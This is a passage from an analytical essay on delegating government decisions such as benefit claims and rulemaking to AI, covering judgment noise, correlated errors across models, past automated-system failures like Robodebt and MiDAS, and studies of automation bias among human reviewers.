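Defenders of AI also point out that people with similar cases often get different decisions from different officials. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. They describe a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary defendants. The average prison term was 7.0 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average. The judges all agreed that the defendant should go to prison in only three of the 16 cases.

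Real decisions vary widely too. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions by immigration judges in the same courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The applicants' cases differed, unlike those of the imaginary defendants, but it is hard to believe that the differences explain a gap of that size.

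Such errors don't cancel out, because a court that gives one defendant three years too many and another three years too few has treated both wrongly. With a single AI system, the decision would at least not depend on which official gets the file. *Management of automated decision-making*, the Australian National Audit Office's outline of a possible audit, likewise says that automation can support consistent and timely decisions.

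The argument for uniform treatment holds only if the system gives the same answer to the same case each time, and language models often don't. A claimant's outcome might then vary from one run of the model to the next, as it now can from one caseworker to another. An ordinary program that averages three monthly wages gives the same result every time, so uniformity is a better argument for fixed formulas than for language models.

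Institutions can also reduce noise without automation. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated that the typical difference between two US federal judges' average sentences fell from 17% to 11% after sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. A good deal of variation remained, but a judge still heard each defendant.

A uniform system may also be uniformly wrong. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein measure overall error with a standard formula from statistics:

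mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, so the mean squared error is bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose every claimant in a group should receive £100 a week. Caseworkers award the right amount on average, but with a standard deviation of £20, so their mean squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. An AI system awards everyone £85, so its mean squared error is 15² + 0² = 225.

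By this measure the AI is better, even though it underpays every claimant. The formula treats overpayments and underpayments of the same size as equally bad, which few people would accept for a subsistence benefit. If the caseworkers' errors follow a bell curve, their underpayments average about £8 a week across all claimants, compared with £15 for the AI. The AI's fault may be easier to fix because it is in one place, but until then claimants are worse off on average under the uniform system.

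### More capacity and the same incentives

The Transportation Department has also argued for using AI to write rules faster. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 a presenter told department staff that Google's Gemini model could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of a meeting.

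Delays in making rules can do harm, including deaths when a safety rule comes late, but rushing a rule can also lead to deaths. Several staff members objected to the plan, and Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) doubts that governments' problem is a lack of capacity. He is responding to an essay by Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Caputo argued that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and remember, and make their reasoning easier to examine. Broughel replies that officials often decide for reasons that never appear in the public record. If their incentives stay the same, AI may only help them write better justifications for what they already wanted to do.

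Broughel's main example is the process in which US agencies publish a proposed rule and invite comments. A detailed comment used to take expertise and money, which suggested that the writer had something at stake and something to say. In one official survey, almost all of the 52 government offices said that comments had led to substantive changes in their rules. If AI lets anyone produce an expert-sounding comment, agencies may start to discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fake.

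Officials have already used AI to pursue goals they had set beforehand. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* describes the episode and quotes the economist Ben Zipperer, who points out that a government agency, unlike a company, does not lose sales when its service gets worse.

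In a note published with Broughel's article, Caputo agrees that incentives matter and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most kinds of intellectual work) could help create better incentives by letting Congress, the courts and the public oversee agencies' decisions directly.

Caputo's reply is plausible where an overseer can compare a decision with independent evidence. An AI auditor could check a benefit refusal against the claimant's payslips, whatever reasons the office gave. It would have much more trouble identifying an agency's real motive for a regulation if it could read only the published justification. Congress and the courts would also have to want to know, and Caputo leaves open whether anyone will use AI this way.

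Benefits offices have incentive problems too. If a ministry judges an office only by how quickly it clears claims, the office can do well by immediately refusing every doubtful claim. The ministry could discourage this by having independent staff re-examine a random sample of decisions each month and by publishing the share of wrongful refusals next to the average wait.

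## The case against: one fault repeated across many decisions

Opponents of extensive delegation argue that errors do more harm when they occur together, so an institution that compares only average error rates will underestimate the danger of relying on one system. Suppose two benefits offices report the same share of wrongful decisions. In one, 500 caseworkers each make their own mistakes. In the other, a single AI system decides every claim, so a fault in it affects every claimant whose file triggers it.

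### The same average with a different risk

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together, usually because the decisions share a model, a data source or a rule. Suppose an office makes n decisions, each with a probability p of being wrong, and r is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The office should expect np errors whatever the value of r. How far the actual number is likely to be from np depends on the variance, which is

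n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r].

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for AI agents that vote on an answer. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of errors typically is from the expected number. The table shows the results for 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 5%.

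| Correlation (r) | Expected errors | Standard deviation | What the office could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | about 69 | Almost always between 4,800 and 5,200 errors |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | about 2,180 | 3,000 or 7,000 errors would be unremarkable |
| 1 | 5,000 | about 21,800 | A 5% chance of 100,000 errors, otherwise none |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in any two files. But 100,000 decisions form about five billion pairs, and their combined effect makes the standard deviation more than 30 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The last row describes an office that thinks there is a 5% chance its new system has a fault that will make every decision wrong, and otherwise expects no errors.

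If every error costs £1,000, the expected loss is £5 million in all three rows, so correlation makes no difference. Correlation matters when each error does more harm the more errors there are. Suppose everyone who is wronged appeals, and the tribunal can hear 6,000 appeals a year. If errors are independent, it can almost certainly hear them all. At a correlation of 0.01, there is roughly a 30% chance that it can't. In the all-or-none case, there is a 5% chance of 100,000 appeals, which would take more than 16 years to hear. A tenant near the end of that queue is much worse off than one whose appeal is heard within a year.

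### People whom every system gets wrong

Correlation also affects who bears the errors. Suppose a tenant is entitled to housing benefit, child benefit and a disability payment, and three separate systems each wrongly refuse 5% of the people they assess. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If one shared fault causes all the errors, it is 1 in 20. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call refusal by every system a systemic failure, and measure it by dividing the observed rate by the rate that independent errors would produce, which here gives 0.05 / 0.000125 = 400.

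With independent errors, about 14% of tenants would lose at least one payment, compared with 5% under the shared fault. But the shared fault is still worse if losing all three payments does more than three times as much harm as losing one. This seems likely, since a tenant who loses one payment may be able to cover the rent with the other two.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data makes systemic failures more common. They trained models on related tasks, such as predicting whether a person has a job or health insurance, using either the same people's records or separate samples. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, even where the error rates were almost identical. Comparisons between racial groups showed little of this effect, so an audit by group could have missed it. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model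 that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In the image experiments, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same individuals less often than models trained from scratch.

These models were small by current standards, but the problem also arises when people try again elsewhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that someone who applies to several providers with similar models may in effect get only one try. A consistent system can be worse than an erratic one because it will wrongly refuse the same applicant every time.

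Sharing a system can make decisions worse on average even when the system is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two employers who each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. One employer, picked at random, hires its top choice, and the other then hires the highest remaining applicant on its list.

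Suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. An employer's panel ranks her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm 70% of the time. When a ranking has the wrong person first, the order of the other two is random. If both employers use panels, the first to choose hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the other panel's separate ranking places her above the other remaining applicant 70% of the time, so one of the employers hires her in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of cases. If both use the algorithm, the second employer has to take the second name on the same list, so one of them hires her in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of cases.

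Each employer still has a reason to switch. When both use panels, each has a 44% chance of hiring her. If one switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 50.5% and the other's falls to 40.5%. The other can then raise its chance to 42.5% by switching too, but both end up worse off than when they started. In this example, the loss disappears if the algorithm ranks her first more than 76% of the time.

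This result is relevant to public bodies that fill a limited number of places, such as jobs or scholarships. It doesn't apply directly to benefit claims, because granting one claim doesn't normally affect the others. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

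### How often different models make the same mistake

The correlation in the table is between different claims decided by one system, but researchers have mostly measured whether different models get the same question wrong. Their results bear on whether an office can protect itself by using several models, and whether someone refused by one body has a real second chance at another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

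*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern when language models judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download, was 0.07.

The variance formula also implies that a group of n models is equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1) r] independent opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between forecasts from the same model and 0.40 between forecasts from different models. By this measure, ten forecasters using one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten using different models to about 2.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*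 (2026) similarly reports that nine models from seven families supplied about two independent votes, and that using more than five models hardly helped.

Every model can fail on the same cases even when the correlation between pairs of models' errors is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. The sample is small, but no method of choosing among these models' answers could have got those 17 problems right.

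Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose 90% of claims are easy and two models always get them right. On the other 10%, each model is wrong half the time, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong on 5% of all claims, but both are wrong on 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% we would expect if every claim were equally hard. The correlation between their errors is about 0.47, even though the models have no fault in common.

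When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, the excess agreement in two large datasets shrank sharply and in some cases became negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model in a sample would make the affected questions look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the monoculture almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that measured monoculture depends on which models a researcher includes and how she defines independence.

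The cause makes little difference to a claimant whose file every available model gets wrong, but it matters more to an office choosing between AI and caseworkers. If caseworkers find the same files hard, replacing them with AI adds less correlation between errors than the raw figures suggest. These studies compare the models only with one another, so they can't show whether caseworkers struggle with the same files.

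### Four automated systems that harmed people on a large scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's income from tax records, averaged it over time, and compared the result with what they had reported. An expert who prepared a report for the Royal Commission, the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that this assumed people had stable earnings throughout the year. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, July to December, then claims benefits while earning nothing from January to June. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she claimed.

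The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

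From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment benefit fraud and set penalties. MiDAS looked for discrepancies in people's records, sent them a questionnaire, and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud, according to a federal appeals court in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics (2019). The state garnished wages and seized tax refunds. It later reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% were wrong, the Associated Press reported (2017). When fraud is rare, many flags from even an accurate detector are false, but MiDAS turned flags into penalties without an investigation.

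The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) stopped the automatic decisions in August 2015. In January 2017, a judge approved an agreement that halted collections until staff had reviewed each case. By August 2017, the state had reviewed over 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, the Associated Press reported. An earlier state audit found that the agency had failed to notify people properly, which kept them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

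Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, two former senior officials, write in an article criticising the UAE plan that a self-learning system in the Netherlands wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. They say that the system treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk, that parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and that the state took more than 2,000 children into care. The tax authority had used its risk model since 2013. After years of pressure from parents, journalists and politicians, a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The model was not the only cause of the harm, because officials also read the law strictly and reclaimed whole benefits over small mistakes.

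In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgments with an algorithm that decided how much home care disabled people would receive. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that people with conditions such as cerebral palsy lost 20% to 50% of their care overnight in Arkansas and in Idaho, which made a similar change, but they don't give the total number affected. They also say that nobody, including its creators, could fully explain how the Arkansas system worked. A state judge barred the algorithm in 2018 because officials had not followed the procedure for adopting a new rule, which would have been grounds to bar an accurate algorithm too.

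These cases show that a fault can persist for years after people start complaining about it. They are well known because they went badly wrong, so they don't show how often automated systems fail. Sweden's auditors, for example, found that automation had usually improved legal certainty.

### What carries over to current AI

None of these systems was a language model. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, MiDAS and the Arkansas algorithm followed programmed rules, and the Dutch system was a statistical model trained on past cases.

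A language model might have avoided some of the harm. It could have read a student's explanation that she worked only until December, which an averaging formula can't do. Some of its mistakes would also vary from run to run, making them less correlated than those of a fixed rule. But if officials told it to treat averaged income as proof of a debt, it could repeat Robodebt's mistake in fluent, personalised letters.

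A language model's faults could be harder to diagnose than those of a conventional program. Anyone can understand what is wrong with averaging a student's income, and a programmer can find the line of code that does it. If a language model rates applicants with foreign-sounding names as slightly more suspicious, no single line of code may be responsible. An office could detect the bias by changing only the names on a set of test files, but only if it thought to run that test.

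A fault could also spread across agencies. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh note that each earlier failure involved one system in one agency. Under the UAE plan, federal bodies will develop and run their agents on a common platform. If many of those agents use the same model, one weakness could affect tax, residency and benefit decisions at once.

Much of the damage in Australia and Michigan came from how officials used the systems. They let a computer's output create a debt or a penalty, left people to disprove it, and kept doing this at high volume. A better model would not correct any of these choices, though it might produce fewer false accusations.

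### Repairing a fault once for everyone

Defenders of delegation reply that a central fault is easier to repair. If 500 caseworkers misunderstand a rule in different ways, the office has to find and retrain each of them, whereas it can correct a single system that misapplies the rule, search its records for affected claims and decide them again. In 2020, for example, a single government decision reduced to zero every Robodebt debt that relied on averaging, including those of people who had never complained.

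Somebody has to notice a fault before it can be corrected. An office that re-examines 200 random decisions will almost certainly find a fault that affects 5% of claims, since the chance of missing it is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. If the fault affects only one claim in 1,000, a sample of that size will miss it 82% of the time. The examiners also need to apply the law rather than the system's rule, because examiners who checked only Robodebt's arithmetic would have found very little wrong.

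The office must then be willing to stop. Australia's government had plenty of warnings about Robodebt by the end of 2016 but wasn't willing to act on them. Such delays do more harm when a system works quickly. Robodebt sent more than 20,000 notices a week in late 2016, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. At 20,000 a week, a ten-week delay means another 200,000 notices.

Correcting past decisions takes longer than correcting the system. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reported that nearly 40,000 people had received refunds, but the state was still looking for about 500 others more than three years after it had stopped the automatic decisions. Refunds also can't undo harms such as an eviction or the years a child spent in care.

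Correcting a fault in a language model can cause new errors. A new instruction that fixes decisions about students might change the model's decisions about seasonal workers. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, instructions or tools change, because earlier test results may no longer be valid. To correct a central fault, an office therefore needs independent checks, complete records, money for compensation and someone with the power to stop the system. With all of these, it could well correct the fault faster than it could correct hundreds of caseworkers.

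### Bad rules that people apply

People can repeat a mistake on a large scale too. If a ministry sends its caseworkers a guide that misstates the income test, even careful caseworkers will all make the same error. Officials designed and defended Robodebt, and the department had used income averaging before. The correlation of errors under AI should therefore be compared with the correlation in a real office, which is well above zero.

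But the harm a bad rule does depends on how completely and how quickly people apply it. Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted recipients, examined their files and asked employers for information, according to passages from the Royal Commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia. An officer who telephoned the student would probably have learned that she stopped working in December. Robodebt removed these checks. Information Age reported that the aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually did in a year. At the old pace, the same mistake would have reached about one fifty-second as many people in a year.

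Michigan's figures also support this. By May 2017, reviewers had reversed about 44% of the re-examined cases in which staff had played some part, compared with 93% of those the computer had decided alone. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible result. The reply is strongest for offices where caseworkers already follow a script and have no time or authority to question it. Where they do question it, their delays and objections limit the damage from a bad rule, and automating the work removes this protection.

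### Staged rollout and a mix of systems

An office can limit the damage by starting small. If a fault affects 5% of claimants, a trial with 2,000 claims will harm about 100 people, compared with 5,000 in a full year's 100,000 claims. But Robodebt also began with a limited release, so starting small isn't enough by itself. The office must also wait for the results. If appeals take six months and the office expands the system after one month, it will learn very little from the trial. It also needs to decide in advance what results would stop the expansion, and preferably have someone other than the project's managers apply that standard. Even then, a trial can't reveal a fault introduced later by a software update or a change in the law.

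Using several systems helps only if they have different faults. Suppose two systems each decide half of the claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing completely. The chance that all claimants receive wrong decisions falls from 5% with one system to 0.25%, but the chance that exactly half of them do rises to 9.5%. This trade is worthwhile if a tribunal or a compensation fund could cope with wrong decisions on half the claims but not on all of them.

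Systems bought from different companies may still share faults. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a mix of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. Suppose an office divides 100,000 claims among ten systems. If their fatal faults were independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors would fall from about 21,800 with one system to 6,900 with ten. If the faults had a correlation of 0.40, as the different models' forecasting errors did, it would fall only to about 14,800.

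The office could choose models that differ more, but some of them may be less accurate. If a system with a 9% error rate takes half the claims from one with a 5% rate, the office should expect 7,000 errors instead of 5,000. Two tenants with identical files might also get different answers, which undermines the argument that AI treats people uniformly. But such differences can also reveal faults. If the office assigns claims at random and one system refuses students' claims three times as often as another, the office has good reason to investigate both.

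## How people respond when the AI is wrong

Institutions that delegate decisions to an AI often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. This protects claimants only if that person notices the mistakes and corrects them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of one, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. The warehouse worker's file contains such evidence, since a caseworker who averaged her pay over three months would see that she qualifies. Researchers have tested how often people in the caseworker's position follow the system anyway, and the results range from most of the time to hardly ever.

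### Errors of commission and omission

People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong output, as when the caseworker copies the AI's refusal, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, software that is supposed to mark files with unusual payments might miss the warehouse worker's, and an officer with her payslips on his screen might let the refusal stand because he sees no mark. Errors of omission are a particular danger when an AI's decision takes effect unless somebody objects.

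*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes these definitions from research on pilots. It describes a 1992 study in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake.

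By definition, a person shows automation bias only if he could have used the evidence that the AI was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload prevents checking. A caseworker with sixty files to clear in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so he may not be biased when he confirms the AI's mistaken refusal of a claim. The claimant still loses her money, but the office would need to give him fewer files, because training him to be more sceptical would achieve little.

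They also exclude people who follow a system to protect themselves. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour well but still preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of making a decision. A caseworker might likewise confirm a refusal he thinks is wrong if his manager questions every override.

### Weak and strong automation bias

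Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong when he considers it and follows the system anyway. A caseworker with weak bias confirms the refusal without opening the payroll record. One with strong bias opens it, finds that the average is below the limit, and still confirms the refusal because he assumes the system is more reliable than he is. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence, and think strong bias involves excessive trust and conflicts with an official's duty to use his own judgment when the stakes are high. Reminding staff to open the file could correct weak bias but not strong bias.

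Two experiments suggest that people can be strongly biased towards an AI's advice, though some doubt this. In one, a 2025 study by Rosbach and others, 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times, so wrong advice replaced a sound judgment in about 7% of the estimates made with AI.

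In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, participants saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with him. Among those who thought he was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

A sceptic can reply that deferring is often sensible, because someone who is unsure of his own estimate and knows that the system is usually right has a good reason to prefer its answer. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's real performance justifies, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers. He still accepts its high-risk label for an applicant with irregular but legitimate income,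 because the system has generally worked well for him.

This seems right for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust that score. It is less convincing for the pathologists. They may have had no way of knowing which of the 67 changes would help, so it seems arbitrary to count the 38 bad ones as bias and the 29 good ones as sensible.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People probably accept an AI's mistakes partly because accepting an answer takes less effort than working it out. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to each check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to make corrections were more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. A benefits office creates the same incentive if an officer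 can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a justification to override it.

People may also check a system less carefully after seeing it do well. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which users relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving an AI can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its errors. Suppose an AI gets 10% of claims wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of claims end in an uncorrected error. If a new version gets only 5% wrong but the caseworkers check less carefully and catch only 20% of its errors, 4% of claims still end in an uncorrected error.

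Some people trust machines before they have any experience with them. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human aid. When the researchers explained why the automated aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Fluent wording may also lead people to accept wrong answers, since a well-written false statement looks much like a true one. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, some participants said that fluent, plausible answers could cause bias. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, treats this as a hypothesis that the studies he found did not test directly. An experiment could test it by giving people the same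 wrong answer in either polished or clumsy wording and comparing how often they accept each version.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but their estimates were much further off when they did. The difficulty of checking the AI's output may matter more. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people are more likely to defer when an output is harder to verify.

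### What happens when doctors get bad advice

Medical experiments have produced some of the largest effects. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose work Sánchez reviews, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

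These figures compare images with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping the readers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by 60 percentage points compared with working alone. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the images with wrong suggestions wrong.

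Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

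Physicians given unchanged AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the reasoning scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed ones, the adjusted loss on those three was about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians looked at them.

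The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without support.

Errors of omission occur in medicine too. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated computer system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the system increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no advice. Sánchez reports that people read mammograms much less accurately when an AI missed a cancer.

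### Evidence that the effect can be small

Many experiments give people an unfamiliar task and no reason to care about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers also earned more by finishing quickly. Two others gave experts tasks unlike those in their jobs. When experts did the kind of task they do at work, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

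This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to officials. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were also doing the kind of task they do at work, and many of them still followed wrong suggestions. Perhaps they would have checked more carefully if real patients had been at risk. A difficult image is also harder to interpret with certainty than a payslip.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In easier rounds, where they could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in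 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets made this error 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the comparison can't establish this, partly because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

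Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when the algorithm is more reliable. The 45% figure probably overstates this aversion, because advice counted as followed only if the participant changed her answer, and, judging by the number of trials, people who had agreed with the AI from the start seem to have been included. Still, aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane.

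*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two Chinese hospitals that checked for automation bias in ordinary practice. The chatbot interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist, including possible diagnoses. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, about a third of whom did not use the chatbot. If the doctors had been copying its conclusions, their notes on patients who used it should have differed from their notes on the others. The two sets of notes were almost indistinguishable in a statistical test.

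This is encouraging, but the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone, and doctors looked at it for about 15 seconds on average. The researchers also introduced no deliberate errors. When the chatbot is right, a doctor who defers to it will write much the same note as one who works out the diagnosis independently, so the result is little evidence of what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

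Differences in measurement exaggerate the gap between these results. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all their estimates with AI, including those where the advice was good, while the radiologists' 20% and 46% cover only images with wrong suggestions. But even for wrong advice alone, the rates range from less than a tenth of trials for the cadets to most of the images for inexperienced radiologists. A benefits office can't assume that any of these rates applies to its caseworkers. They know the rules and do this work every day, which should help them, but they may also be short of time and rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

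### When the output fits what people already believe

Reviewers may accept or reject an AI's advice according to their own prejudices. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. Their three experiments in the Netherlands found no general automation bias: participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

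The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for the public. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. It is hard to know how long such alertness lasts.

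Selective adherence could produce unequal results even if the AI treats groups equally. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses benefits to 100 claimants from each of two ethnic groups. If caseworkers correct 60 of the mistakes in one group and 30 in the other, 40 people in the first group and 70 in the second go without benefits. An audit of the AI alone would not detect this difference.

People can also accept a false output because it supports a conclusion they have already reached. In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the next month. West Midlands Police had given the group intelligence that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place. In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, wrote to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the reference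 to the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He had previously believed it came from a Google search.

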